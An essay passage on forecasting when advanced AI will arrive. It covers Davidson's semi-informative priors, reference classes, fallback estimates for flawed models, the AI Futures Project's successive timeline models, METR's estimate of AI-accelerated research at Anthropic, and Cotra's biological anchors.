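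Davidson's report, published by Open Philanthropy in March 2021, tried to improve on Laplace's rule of succession. Applying the rule to the 64 years of failure up to 2020, Davidson got a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. But the rule's uniform prior implies that AI research, starting in 1956, had a 50% chance of success in its first year and a 91% chance within its first ten. Those odds were too optimistic for such an ambitious project, and a forecast that starts out too high will still be too high after 64 failures.

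Davidson therefore let the forecaster choose the first-trial probability, the chance of success in the first year. If it is 1/N, the chance of success in the next year after n failures is 1/(N + n), with Davidson's usual setting for how quickly to learn from failure. Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. Davidson's central choice was 1/300. After 64 failures, that falls only to 1/364, because someone who expected the work to take centuries learns little from a few decades without success. This gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036.

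The first-trial probability mattered more than any other input, and Davidson used four reference classes to choose it:

| Reference class | First-trial probability it suggests |
|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000, perhaps 1/300 or even 1/50 |
| Major technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 |
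| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 |
| Well-known mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 |

Davidson considered the first class the most informative and the last the least informative, even though the last had the best data. Davidson also considered all four arguments weak and preferred a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100.

The other important choice was what counts as a trial. A year with ten times as many AI researchers and far more powerful computers presumably has a better chance of success than a year in the 1960s. So Davidson also tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in either the total researcher-years spent on AI so far or the computation used in the largest training run. Both quantities were growing fast, so these definitions put many trials in the years before 2036 and raised the forecast.

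| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting only from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| A 1% increase in researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| A 1% increase in computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Davidson then averaged over the types of trial, gave some weight to AGI being impossible, and arrived at an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%. The long history of failed attempts to build AGI, often cited as evidence that it must be far away, can bring a high forecast down to about 5%, but not much lower. A forecaster who says 1% must have thought from the start that AGI would take many centuries.

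A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an explanation of the report, argued that it makes no sense to speak of a clear-cut "first trial", let alone to give it a probability. A commenter on *Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession* pointed out that technology improves, so later years should have a higher chance of success than earlier ones.

Davidson had tested a version that partly answers both. In it, researchers have to complete several steps in order, so success is very unlikely at first, becomes more likely and then slowly becomes less so. If both versions give the same chance of success in the first hundred years, their yearly chances differ by no more than a factor of about two after 50 years of research. The objection is right about 1957 but makes less difference to a forecast from 2026. This answer works only for a forecaster who has no idea how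 many steps remain, because one who knows something about that has better evidence than a count of failed years.

The framework leaves out everything about what AI systems can do, which turned out to be the main problem with using it as a fallback. Davidson did this deliberately, and meant the result as a starting point that other evidence would change. He calculates that if AGI has not arrived by 2025, the chance of AGI by 2036 should fall from 8.0% to 4.6%. AGI did not arrive, but METR estimates that the time horizon rose from about 3.5 minutes for the original GPT-4, in 2023, to more than five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, in late 2025. The framework counts those years as failures like any others without AGI, so it lowers the probability of AGI during the period when AI was improving fastest.

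### Choosing a reference class

Laplace's rule, Gott's rule and Davidson's framework all require the forecaster to choose which class of cases to compare AI with. Human-level AI belongs to the class of goals that researchers have pursued for decades without success, which suggests a low probability for the next few years. But AI also belongs to the class of technologies whose performance is growing exponentially, which suggests a much higher probability. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem, and no theorem settles it, because every event belongs to countless classes.

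The standard advice, from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, is to use the most specific class with reliable statistics. A doctor estimating how long a patient will live should use figures for people of that age with that disease, not figures for everyone. For AI, the most specific class would combine the two above: goals that people have pursued for decades, where a relevant measure of performance has recently been growing exponentially. There are no good statistics for that class. Thorn's *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* argues against what it describes as the usual view, that nobody can draw a conclusion when two classes disagree and there are no data on the cases that belong to both. A forecaster who has to give a number can't follow that view anyway.

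More data would help if there were many similar predictions to make. A bank that forecasts thousands of loan defaults can compare different ways of grouping its customers and keep the one that predicts best. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem in this way across many predictions, but can't solve it for a single one. A forecast of when AGI will arrive is a single prediction, because AGI will arrive at most once.

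A forecaster still has grounds for preferring one reference class to another. The members of a class should share whatever causes the outcome, which is why Davidson gave little weight to mathematical conjectures despite their good data. The forecaster can also apply the same method to other cases and see whether the results are absurd, as Davidson did with the technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020. If about ten of them would transform society, a high first-trial probability for each would imply a revolution every few years, which is far more often than revolutions have occurred. Davidson also suggested testing the method on the technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important. Davidson did not carry out this test, but it would be more useful than further argument about which class sounds right.

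A forecast based on the 70-year record treats 2026 as just another year, although a researcher in 1970 had no AI system that could write useful software. The seven-year trend includes recent progress, so it is closer to what Reichenbach wanted, but it measures the length of self-contained tasks, not the ability to replace a person. The trend is therefore the better starting point for the next five years, with a substantial allowance for the chance that it breaks or measures the wrong thing. For the next fifty years, a seven-year trend is much weaker evidence, and the longer record deserves more weight.

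### A failed model does not erase the evidence

If the model is wrong, the forecaster's fallback estimate still has to reflect everything else they know. If a forecast fails because its author left out a chip shortage, the figures on AI's past progress are as accurate as before. Going back to Laplace's 6.6% whenever a model looks doubtful would discard those figures.

How much of the evidence still holds depends on how the model failed. If METR's tasks are a poor guide to real work, its time-horizon trend loses much of its value, but other evidence, such as revenue, does not rest on those tasks. According to the AI Futures Project, the coding agent Claude Code had annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion by early February 2026, nine months after its release. The project also gave a little weight to the fact that some researchers at AI companies, whose judgment it respects, expected AI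 to automate AI research soon. Researchers who work on a product may well be too optimistic about it, but if none of them expected this, that would be evidence against early dates.

Other measures of AI capability are also rising, though at different rates. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on questions they had to answer without first writing out their reasoning. The best models had a 50% chance of correctly answering questions that take people about three minutes, and this time has doubled roughly every year since 2019. A forecaster who stops trusting METR's measure could reasonably expect slower progress, but has no reason to expect progress to stop.

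Some evidence favours a slowdown. *METR time horizons now 10x year* argued in 2026 that growth would probably return to a slower pace that year or the next, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) made up a sizable share of spending on computation. But later in 2026 Faisal reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, which shows no return yet to the old pace of seven months. The speed-up METR estimated at Anthropic is a reason to include some acceleration in the fallback too.

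### A fallback with three parts

We can apply this to the invented model from the start, with its one-hour tasks and 1,000-hour milestone. If every doubling time from four to eight months is equally likely, the model gives an 80% chance of reaching the milestone within six years.

If the model is inadequate, the trend might stall, continue but take longer to reach the milestone, or accelerate.

| If the model is wrong | What happens | Chance of the milestone within six years |
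|---|---|---|
| Stalled trend | The doubling time soon rises to two years or more | 5% |
| Continued trend | The doubling time stays at four to eight months, but the milestone turns out to need 10,000-hour tasks | 35% |
| Acceleration | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before | 95% |

In the stalled case, ten doublings would take at least 20 years, and the 5% allows for a recovery. The continued trend belongs in the fallback because a model can be wrong about the milestone while the trend holds. Reaching 10,000 hours takes 13.3 doublings, so each must take less than about 5.4 months to reach it within six years. If doublings accelerate, the milestone would arrive in little more than four years even if the first doubling took eight months, and the remaining 5% allows for other obstacles.

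The weights are a matter of judgment. Gott's rule gives a seven-year trend a 54% chance of lasting six more years, but a forecaster who assumes the model has failed should put the chance lower. For a continued trend, 40% seems reasonable. The remaining 60% might be 40% for a stall, because spending can't grow at its past rate for long, and 20% for acceleration. The fallback is then 0.4 × 5% + 0.4 × 35% + 0.2 × 95%, which is 35%.

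| Weights for stall, continuation and acceleration | Fallback | Forecast with a model weight of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 70%, 20%, 10% | 20% | 62% |
| 40%, 40%, 20% | 35% | 66.5% |
| 20%, 40%, 40% | 53% | 72% |

The first row gives the same 20% as the earlier examples. That figure was pessimistic, since it requires a 70% chance of a stall. Someone who finds the evidence of acceleration at Anthropic convincing might prefer the last row. These rows differ by 33 percentage points in the fallback but by only 10 in the final forecast.

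The fallback has a larger effect on very early and very late dates. The model's range runs from 3.3 to 6.7 years, so it gives no chance of arrival within three years or after twelve. In the middle row's fallback, acceleration alone gives an 8% chance of arrival within three years. If a stalled trend has a 15% chance of reaching the milestone within twelve years, that fallback also gives a 34% chance of arrival after twelve years. With a model weight of 0.7, the final forecast gives about a 2% chance of arrival within three years and a 10% chance of arrival after twelve.

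## How has the AI Futures Project adjusted for what its models leave out?

The AI Futures Project has published several timelines models since April 2025. Its members usually report their own forecasts alongside the model's, and the difference between the two is their allowance for out-of-model error. The updates therefore show how large an allowance experienced forecasters make and whether it has helped.

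### The first models and titotal's critique

The project published two timelines models with AI 2027. One estimated when AI would master a benchmark of AI research tasks, then added time for skills the benchmark does not test. The other extended METR's time horizon to the task length that each forecaster thought a Superhuman Coder (SC) would need, allowing for AI speeding up its own development. Their median dates for SC were 2027 and 2028.

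Lifland's own median was 2030. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, he gave some weight to the possibility that the model was based on confused thinking, used a poor framework or left out factors. He also gave some weight to other methods, which mostly produced later dates.

A computational physicist writing as titotal criticised the time-horizon model in June 2025, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, the main forecasters, each gave about 40% probability to a curve on which every doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, all the doublings together take 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months. The curve therefore reaches an infinite task length in under four years, even if AI can manage only a nanosecond of work today. The accelerating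 version of this report's invented model has the same property and, with a first doubling of six months, reaches infinity after five years.

The definition of the milestone matters much less on an accelerating curve. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years of work, and Jurkovic thought a month and a half would be enough, which is 80 times shorter. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, that difference moves the forecast date by about 28 months. On the accelerating curve, starting from the model's 15-minute horizon, it moves the date by about eight months.

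The simulations also used exactly 10% and 15 minutes in every run, although the 10% was one of the most influential numbers in the model. So the published range was too narrow even for parameter uncertainty alone. Lifland had already begun to fix this in a newer version. He also agreed to drop one argument for the accelerating curve, that companies now release models sooner after training them. As titotal pointed out, a shrinking delay makes progress look faster on a graph of release dates than it is.

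The AI Futures Project replied in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* that it had never told people to trust the model completely and that its members used other evidence too. Lifland's median of 2030 supports this. But an adjustment made outside the model only helps readers who know about it, and titotal noted that the team had explained very little about how it reached its all-things-considered forecast. The team also conceded that one of its graphs, drawn to illustrate the scenario, was barely within the range of its own simulations. It had not checked this before publication.

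The critic declined to propose an alternative model, arguing that precise yearly forecasts would only encourage overconfidence. This position is consistent, but it leaves no rival forecast to compare with the team's.

### A new model, with adjustments in both directions

In December 2025 the team replaced both models with the AI Futures Model, which has three stages. The first estimates when an Automated Coder (AC) will arrive, using METR's trend to set how much "effective compute" (training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms) an AC requires. The second covers how AI's "research taste", or skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, grows until there is a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). In the third, AI does all the research, and progress depends on whether its taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find.

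With each parameter at its median, the date for SC moved from January 2027 in the accelerating version of the old model to December 2031 in the new one. The AI Futures Project attributes about two of the five years to a smaller speed-up from AI before coding is fully automated. It attributes about one year each to slower projected growth in computing power and staff, the need for computing power to run experiments, and new parameter estimates.

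Lifland wrote that he was glad he had moved his earlier forecast to a later date. However, he was mostly comparing that forecast with the team's new model, which is a poor substitute for comparing it with what actually happens.

He adjusted the new model's output as well, but in opposite directions for the two milestones.

| Milestone | Model's median | Lifland's median | Main reasons for the difference |
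|---|---|---|---|
| AC | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 | Unknown mistakes and limitations; possible shortages of data |
| TED-AI | About mid-2036 | January 2035 | The model omits automated hardware research and automation of the wider economy |

AI that designs better chips and helps build them would increase the computing power available for research. The model leaves out this effect, so its predicted takeoff is too slow if the effect matters. Lifland raised the chance of getting from AC to superintelligence within three years from 43% to 60%. He thought accounting for unknown mistakes would on balance point to a slower takeoff, but that the omissions he could name outweighed them.

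Daniel Kokotajlo kept the model's median and widened the range on both sides. He gave about a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of still having no AGI in 2050. Like Lifland, he felt that caution favoured later dates, but he also had private information that favoured earlier ones.

By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AC had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's had moved by a similar amount. The AI Futures Project gave several reasons, including METR's revised task suite and results from new AI systems. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and his estimate of the task length an AC would need from three years to one. In three months, revised inputs had moved the forecast by about as much as Lifland's entire adjustment for what the model leaves out.

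### Three forecasters in August 2026

The August forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) were the first to exclude government slowdowns explicitly. Until then, the team's supplementary materials had implied that its dates allowed for such slowdowns, while some members assumed the dates did not.

The conditional forecast assumes no deliberate slowdown, so readers who want an overall probability have to account for the chance of one. For example, if the conditional forecast gives a 60% chance of a milestone by some date, and there is a 25% chance of a slowdown that would reduce the milestone's chance to 20%, the overall probability is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%. The switch to conditional forecasts also makes the new dates harder to compare with those of April 2025, when the team's all-things-considered forecast included a rough adjustment for geopolitics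 and the economy.

The August update added two ways of estimating when an AC will arrive. One uses "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the method extrapolates uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an AC. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. The other method extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue to the level each forecaster associates with an AC.

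Lifland again moved his AC forecast later to account for unknown mistakes and data shortages, but by less than he had in April 2025, because the team had tested the new model much more thoroughly. The testing is a good reason to expect fewer bugs and simple conceptual errors, but it gives little evidence about whether the model leaves out a factor that nobody on the team has thought of.

Brendan Halstead's model gave a 70% chance of an AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%. Preliminary tests had put an AI model's research taste on a par with that of human experts, which favoured earlier dates. But he thought poor judgment or unreliable behaviour might hold AI back even as its technical skill grew, and that unknown factors should move the median later.

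For takeoff, Halstead changed the simulations themselves. To allow for automated hardware research, he randomly capped each simulated takeoff at two, five or ten years, or left it uncapped. An eight-year takeoff therefore had a 50% chance of being shortened to five years or less. In a quarter of the simulations, he also set a minimum of six months, in case research has unavoidable delays that the model omits. The team had only recently noticed one such delay, the time needed to retrain AI models with new algorithms.

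Kokotajlo made his forecast of when an AC would arrive slightly more confident than the model's, because his estimates based on time horizons, coding uplift and revenue had all given about the same date.

### How independent were the three methods?

The three methods use different data: METR's tests, estimates of how much AI helps programmers, and company accounts.

But each method only estimates the effective compute that an AC requires. The AI Futures Model then calculates all three dates from the same projections of computing power and staff and the same equations for how AI speeds up research, so an error in any of these affects all three dates. The data also overlap somewhat, since a better coding agent raises both uplift and revenue.

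Kokotajlo chose the inputs to all three methods. He says he guessed the parameters without working out the answers in his head, which is some protection against choosing them to produce a particular date. Still, Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have favoured their existing views without realising it. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested that uplift doubles about every 3.5 months. Kokotajlo used five months, partly in deference to Lifland and to the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. With 3.5 months, the simple calculation gives November 2027 instead of May 2028, so some of the agreement between the methods depends on that choice.

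Kokotajlo also used a fourth method, based on the comparison he and Lifland had made between events and AI 2027 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). Progress at about 75% of the scenario's pace would bring an AC in mid-2027, and he moved his forecast one month earlier because of this result. As with the ten models that shared an assumption, the agreement between methods justifies a little more confidence in the estimate of the compute required, but hardly any in the parts of the model that the methods share.

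### Working backwards from Halstead's numbers

Halstead did not give a model weight or a fallback, but we can calculate which combinations would produce his figures. Rearranging the mixture formula gives:

fallback = (adjusted forecast − w × model's output) ÷ (1 − w)

For a weight of 0.75 and the 2030 forecast, this is (60% − 52.5%) ÷ 0.25 = 30%. The table treats "nearly 90%" as 90%.

| Model weight | Fallback for an AC by 2030 | Fallback for an AC by 2035 |
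|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 70% |
| 0.75 | 30% | 50% |
| 0.85 | 3% | 23% |

All three rows reproduce 60% and 80% exactly. A weight of 0.87 with a fallback of zero for both dates comes close, giving 61% and 78%. Halstead's figures are round enough that the difference means little.

These are very different beliefs. Someone with a weight of 0.5 thinks the model is as likely as not to be inadequate, but expects an AC fairly soon even if it is. Someone with a weight of 0.87 and a fallback of zero trusts the model much more, but is certain that no AC will arrive by 2035 if the model is inadequate. If both learned that the model was inadequate, and nothing else, the first would forecast a 50% chance of an AC by 2030 and the second would forecast 0%. Readers can't tell from a published cut of ten points how the forecaster would respond to learning this, so it would help to publish the fallback as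 well.

### The speed-up at Anthropic

Evidence against the model came in November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

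METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which matches the 1.7x AI speed-up that Lifland and colleagues derived from the report. In August, even Kokotajlo's model distribution, the most aggressive of the three, had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance. The 1.7x estimate also put AI's contribution five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

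Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4x when METR includes other companies' models. If AI caused 80% of an acceleration of 1.4x, its contribution would be 1.3x. Outsiders can't check which figure is closest because of Anthropic's redactions, and METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

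### Filtering the simulations

In response, the team kept its existing model and parameter ranges, and selected the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7x in November 2026. It also made several simple extrapolations, most of which leave out any further acceleration.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, filtered for a 1.7x speed-up | February 2027 (median) |
| Recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
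| Growth in uplift per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Uplift that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |

Requiring the simulations to also show a 1.2x speed-up in May 2026 made the filtered dates later, because many of the simulations that passed the first filter had AI's contribution growing faster than that.

All the authors now expect SAR to arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Before the update, Kokotajlo expected SAR soonest, with a 50% chance before 2029. In January, Lifland's median for TED-AI was 2035.

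Filtering is a standard way to update a model on new evidence, but here it has two weaknesses. The first is that it treats the 1.7x speed-up as known, even though the model gave a reason to doubt it. As an invented example, suppose the August model gave a 30% chance to a speed-up of about 1.3x and a 4% chance to one of about 1.7x, and METR's evidence is three times as likely if the true figure is 1.7x. The lower figure is still more probable, by 30 to 12 (4 × 3). The more a forecaster trusts the model, the less readily they should accept a measurement to which it gave such a low probability.

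A forecaster who does accept the measurement should trust the model less. If the model weight was 0.7, and a speed-up this large had a 4% chance if the model was adequate and a 20% chance if it was not, the weight falls to 0.7 × 4% ÷ (0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 20%), or about 0.32. The filtered median of February 2027 relies fully on both the model and the measurement, so it deserves less weight than its precision suggests. A lower model weight does not bring back the old, later dates, because the alternatives that best explain a 1.7x speed-up are mostly ones in which AI accelerates research more than the model allowed. The forecast used in case the model is wrong therefore has to move earlier too. The team was right to look at simple extrapolations as well.

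### Why was the August model wrong?

Lifland and colleagues considered changing both the model's parameter values and its structure, but reached no firm conclusion. One clue is that AI usually has better research taste in the filtered simulations. In the median case, it had matched a median human researcher by September 2026. The team also infers that AI's contribution to software research has recently been growing by a larger factor with each point of capability. The model may therefore have underestimated how good AI was at research, or how much a given level of ability helps.

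The surprise concerned the part of the model that the team had revised most heavily in December 2025. That revision reduced the speed-up expected before coding is fully automated, which delayed the forecast date by two years. It corrected real mistakes, so going back to the old equations would not make sense. But when a model has errors in both directions, correcting only some of them can make it less accurate. If SAR does arrive in 2027, the discredited April 2025 models will have been more accurate about the dates than their replacement.

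### Was the team right to change its forecast so much?

Some critics think METR's estimate has a more ordinary explanation. AI has to speed up researchers by much more than 2x to double the overall pace of progress, because their work is only one input. Cotra estimates that doubling the pace would take roughly a tenfold increase in the work they get done, close to the 12x that Anthropic's staff informally report.

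In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) finds such figures implausible because even a 7x speed-up would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to use current AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3x for the researchers and 1.10x to 1.12x for overall progress. However, the survey doesn't measure the help that researchers already got from GPT-5.2.

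More compute for experiments could account for some of the rest. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but Tadepalli points out that it did not rule out faster growth in experiment compute, which a company would naturally increase as its researchers became more productive. Doubling experiment compute relative to trend would speed up progress by 1.24x. If the two effects multiply, they come to about 1.4x, which is below METR's main estimate but equal to its figure with other companies included. It would therefore be a mistake to attribute all of the unexplained acceleration to AI.

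The TED-AI forecast is less secure than the SAR forecast because METR studied AI research, and an AI that excels at that might still need data from other fields that is slow to collect. In January, Lifland moved his TED-AI median earlier because the model omitted automated hardware research. Tadepalli's bottleneck, which the model also omits at this step, would move the date later. METR's report has no evidence on which omission matters more.

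Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the forecasts overstate what AI can do in practice. At an 80% success rate, extrapolations of METR's trend give task lengths 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own research work, and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at four months per doubling it would delay a milestone by about 20 months. Naam says the gap has been growing, and the delay would be longer if that continues. This is a serious problem for forecasts based on time horizons, but it matters less for the November forecasts, which start from the pace of progress at Anthropic.

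In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He thinks much of the change should have come months earlier, because the companies had already been describing this acceleration. His probability seems easier to defend than the team's, given how widely METR's estimates vary.

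### Shifting a forecast or widening it

When Lifland and Halstead allowed for unknown factors in the arrival of an AC, they moved their forecasts later. Unknown factors could also bring an AC sooner, and the largest surprise so far was in that direction. They may still be right, since no AC has arrived yet and one surprise is weak evidence about the next. Halstead cut his probability of an AC by 2030 from 70% to 60%, mostly because of things that might go slowly. The cut will improve his expected Brier score if the true chance is below 65% and worsen it if the chance is higher.

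Adjustments for named omissions are easier to judge than an adjustment for "unknown model limitations and mistakes," which gives critics no specific mechanism to examine. Lifland could explain how automated hardware research would shorten takeoff, so other people can argue about whether that automation will happen and how much it would matter.

Kokotajlo's decision in December 2025 to keep the median and widen the range fits the evidence better, although the range needed to be wider still. If the August distribution was roughly normal, a 4% chance in one tail means the speed-up was about 1.75 standard deviations above the centre. Shlyakhter's method for widening forecasts raises that 4% to about 15% with the parameter value that fits physical measurements, and to about 26% with the one that fits energy and population projections. The method would have raised the chance of an equally large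 surprise on the slow side by the same amount.

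## Do omitted factors make AI forecasts too early or too late?

Kokotajlo widened his forecast on both sides, allowing for both early and late surprises. Many people who follow AI think one kind is much more common, but they disagree about which.

Forecasts tend to be too early when they omit something a milestone requires, and too late when they omit another way of reaching it or something that would speed up progress. Suppose a model gives a milestone a 60% chance of arriving by 2035. If the milestone also needs two things that the model leaves out, each with an independent 80% chance of being ready in time, the true chance is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 38%. If the model instead leaves out a second way of reaching the milestone, with an independent 30% chance of working by then, the true chance is 1 − 0.4 × 0.7, or 72%.

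### The case that omissions cause delay

In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, argues that omitted factors make AI forecasts too early. The AI Futures Project wrote its AI 2027 scenario by asking at each step what would most plausibly happen next. Harms compares this to planning a software project or a bike shed, where people tend to underestimate how long the work will take because they assume every step will go smoothly (the planning fallacy). Tariffs on chips, a terrorist attack, a war over Taiwan or harsh regulation could interrupt AI progress. Some surprises, such as a hardware breakthrough, would speed it up, but Harms thinks none could do so by as much as firm regulation or the collapse of civilisation could delay it.

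Omitted factors can delay a milestone by more years than they can bring it forward. If a milestone is forecast to be five years away, no surprise can bring it forward by more than five years, but a war could delay it by twenty. This asymmetry affects the mean more than the median. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a shock delays the milestone to year 15, a 20% chance that a breakthrough brings it forward to year 3, and a 60% chance that it arrives in year 5 as forecast. The mean is 6.6 years, but the median is still 5. Delays would have to be more likely than speed-ups, not just larger, to move the median later. Harms lists more things that could slow AI down than speed it up, which suggests that delays may be more likely, but he gives no separate argument for that.

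The argument is also strongest for near-term forecasts. AI 2027 came out in April 2025 and reached its climax by the end of 2027, so it could be too late by less than three years. A forecast of 2050 made in 2020 could be up to 30 years too late.

The planning fallacy affects forecasts built from a list of steps more than forecasts that extend a trend, since the trend already includes ordinary setbacks. METR's data since 2019, for example, span a pandemic and a chip shortage. A forecaster still has to allow for shocks larger than any in the data, such as a war over Taiwan.

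FutureSearch's *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines* (2025) gives more specific reasons for delay. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, co-wrote the timelines research behind AI 2027 but expected most of the milestones much later. It had four main objections:

- Real-world experiments can take weeks, months or years, and researchers need the results before they know what to try next.
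- Programmers and researchers rely on a vast amount of knowledge about their organisation and colleagues. AI 2027 allowed for this, but perhaps not enough.
- The scenario needs at least one company to devote most of its resources to AI for its own use, and companies may prefer to sell products.
- If development takes longer than in the scenario, governments have more time to intervene.

The first two objections concern missing requirements, which could still cause long delays. The third looks weaker than it did in 2025. Anthropic's revenue has grown faster than the leading company's in AI 2027, and METR's November estimate suggests that Anthropic's research sped up at the same time, so commercial success does not seem to have held research back. The fourth objection explains how one delay can lead to another, but it doesn't help predict the first delay.

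Harms also expects more bottlenecks than AI 2027 describes. For example, combining the work of thousands of AI workers might take more and more computing power. Yet Harms expects all this to slow progress only slightly, and puts the most likely date for humans losing control of the world in 2028 instead of late 2027.

### The case that omissions make forecasts too late

Simple extrapolations often extend each input separately, so they miss the effects of AI on its own development. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* describe how these effects could build on each other. Better AI automates more tasks, so it becomes more valuable and attracts more investment, which pays for further improvements. Automation can also speed up hardware research, which makes computing cheaper.

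Investment in AI may now have less room to grow. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, notes that capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and that producing chips much faster would require dramatic economic changes. A forecast that assumes investment will keep rising at the same rate could therefore be too early, even though rising investment made past forecasts too late.

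Forecasters also can't list methods that nobody has invented. In 2024 AI companies began training "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI (2026) credits these models with contributing to faster progress on benchmarks. Forecasters who extrapolated earlier trends would have missed both the cause and the size of this speed-up.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made a more general argument of this kind against a forecast centred on the 2050s. He argued that if existing methods were going to take until then, people would work hard to find better ones and would probably succeed before then. The milestone would therefore arrive early if either the existing methods or a new one worked quickly. This is the second route from the example above, and the argument makes sense for any goal that many people are pursuing with a lot of money. But the routes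 are not fully independent, because a chip shortage would slow all of them.

### The first predictions

The oldest AI forecasts support the case for delay. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted in the journal *Operations Research* that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. A computer first beat the world chess champion in a match in 1997, 29 years after the deadline. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Simon expected that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Marvin Minsky wrote in *Computation* (1967) that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be largely solved.

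These forecasters seem to have overlooked some of what AI would require. Early programs could prove theorems in logic and play simple games, but skills that people find easy, such as seeing and understanding speech, turned out to need far more computation and data than anyone had at the time.

People remember Simon's and Minsky's forecasts partly because they were so wrong, but others in the field were less optimistic. When the British researcher Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists in 1972, nearly all expected machine intelligence at the level of a human adult to take at least 20 years.

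### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" made the opposite mistake, at least in its inputs. It forecast when AI would become transformative, meaning roughly as important as the Industrial Revolution, in three steps:

1. Estimate how much computation it would take to train such an AI with the algorithms of 2020. Cotra compared it with several biological quantities, the anchors, such as the computation done by a human brain or by all the animal brains in evolutionary history, and gave each a weight.
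2. Estimate how fast better algorithms reduce that requirement, how fast computation gets cheaper and how fast companies raise their spending.
3. Find the year when the largest affordable training run meets the requirement.

Cotra's median forecast was about 2050. According to a summary on Epoch AI's website, she gave the anchors a combined weight of 90% and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low. So she allowed for the anchors failing, but only in a way that would make AI arrive later.

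Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) reviews the forecast using a report card by John Crox that compares its assumptions with later data. Cotra had assumed that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold each year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Getting from GPT-3 to the forecast's requirement took about twelve factors of ten in effective compute, which would take about 22 years at the assumed rate and less than 12 at the observed one. The real model is more complicated, but this calculation shows how much the forecast depends on the growth rate.

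Most of the error came from algorithms. Cotra assumed they would become about 30% more efficient each year, but they became about 200% more efficient. If we correct only this number, effective compute grows about 8.3-fold a year, so the twelve factors of ten take 13 years.

Cotra estimated algorithmic progress mainly from a single study of image recognition, in which the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months. This is a gain of 68% a year, which was already too slow. Cotra then lowered the estimate further, partly because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative AI that nobody has yet built. Alexander reports that later research found the opposite problem. Researchers had already found most of the improvements for the image task because it was easy, but there was still a lot to gain on the hardest tasks. Cotra's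 adjustment for what the data might have missed was reasonable at the time, but it made the forecast less accurate.

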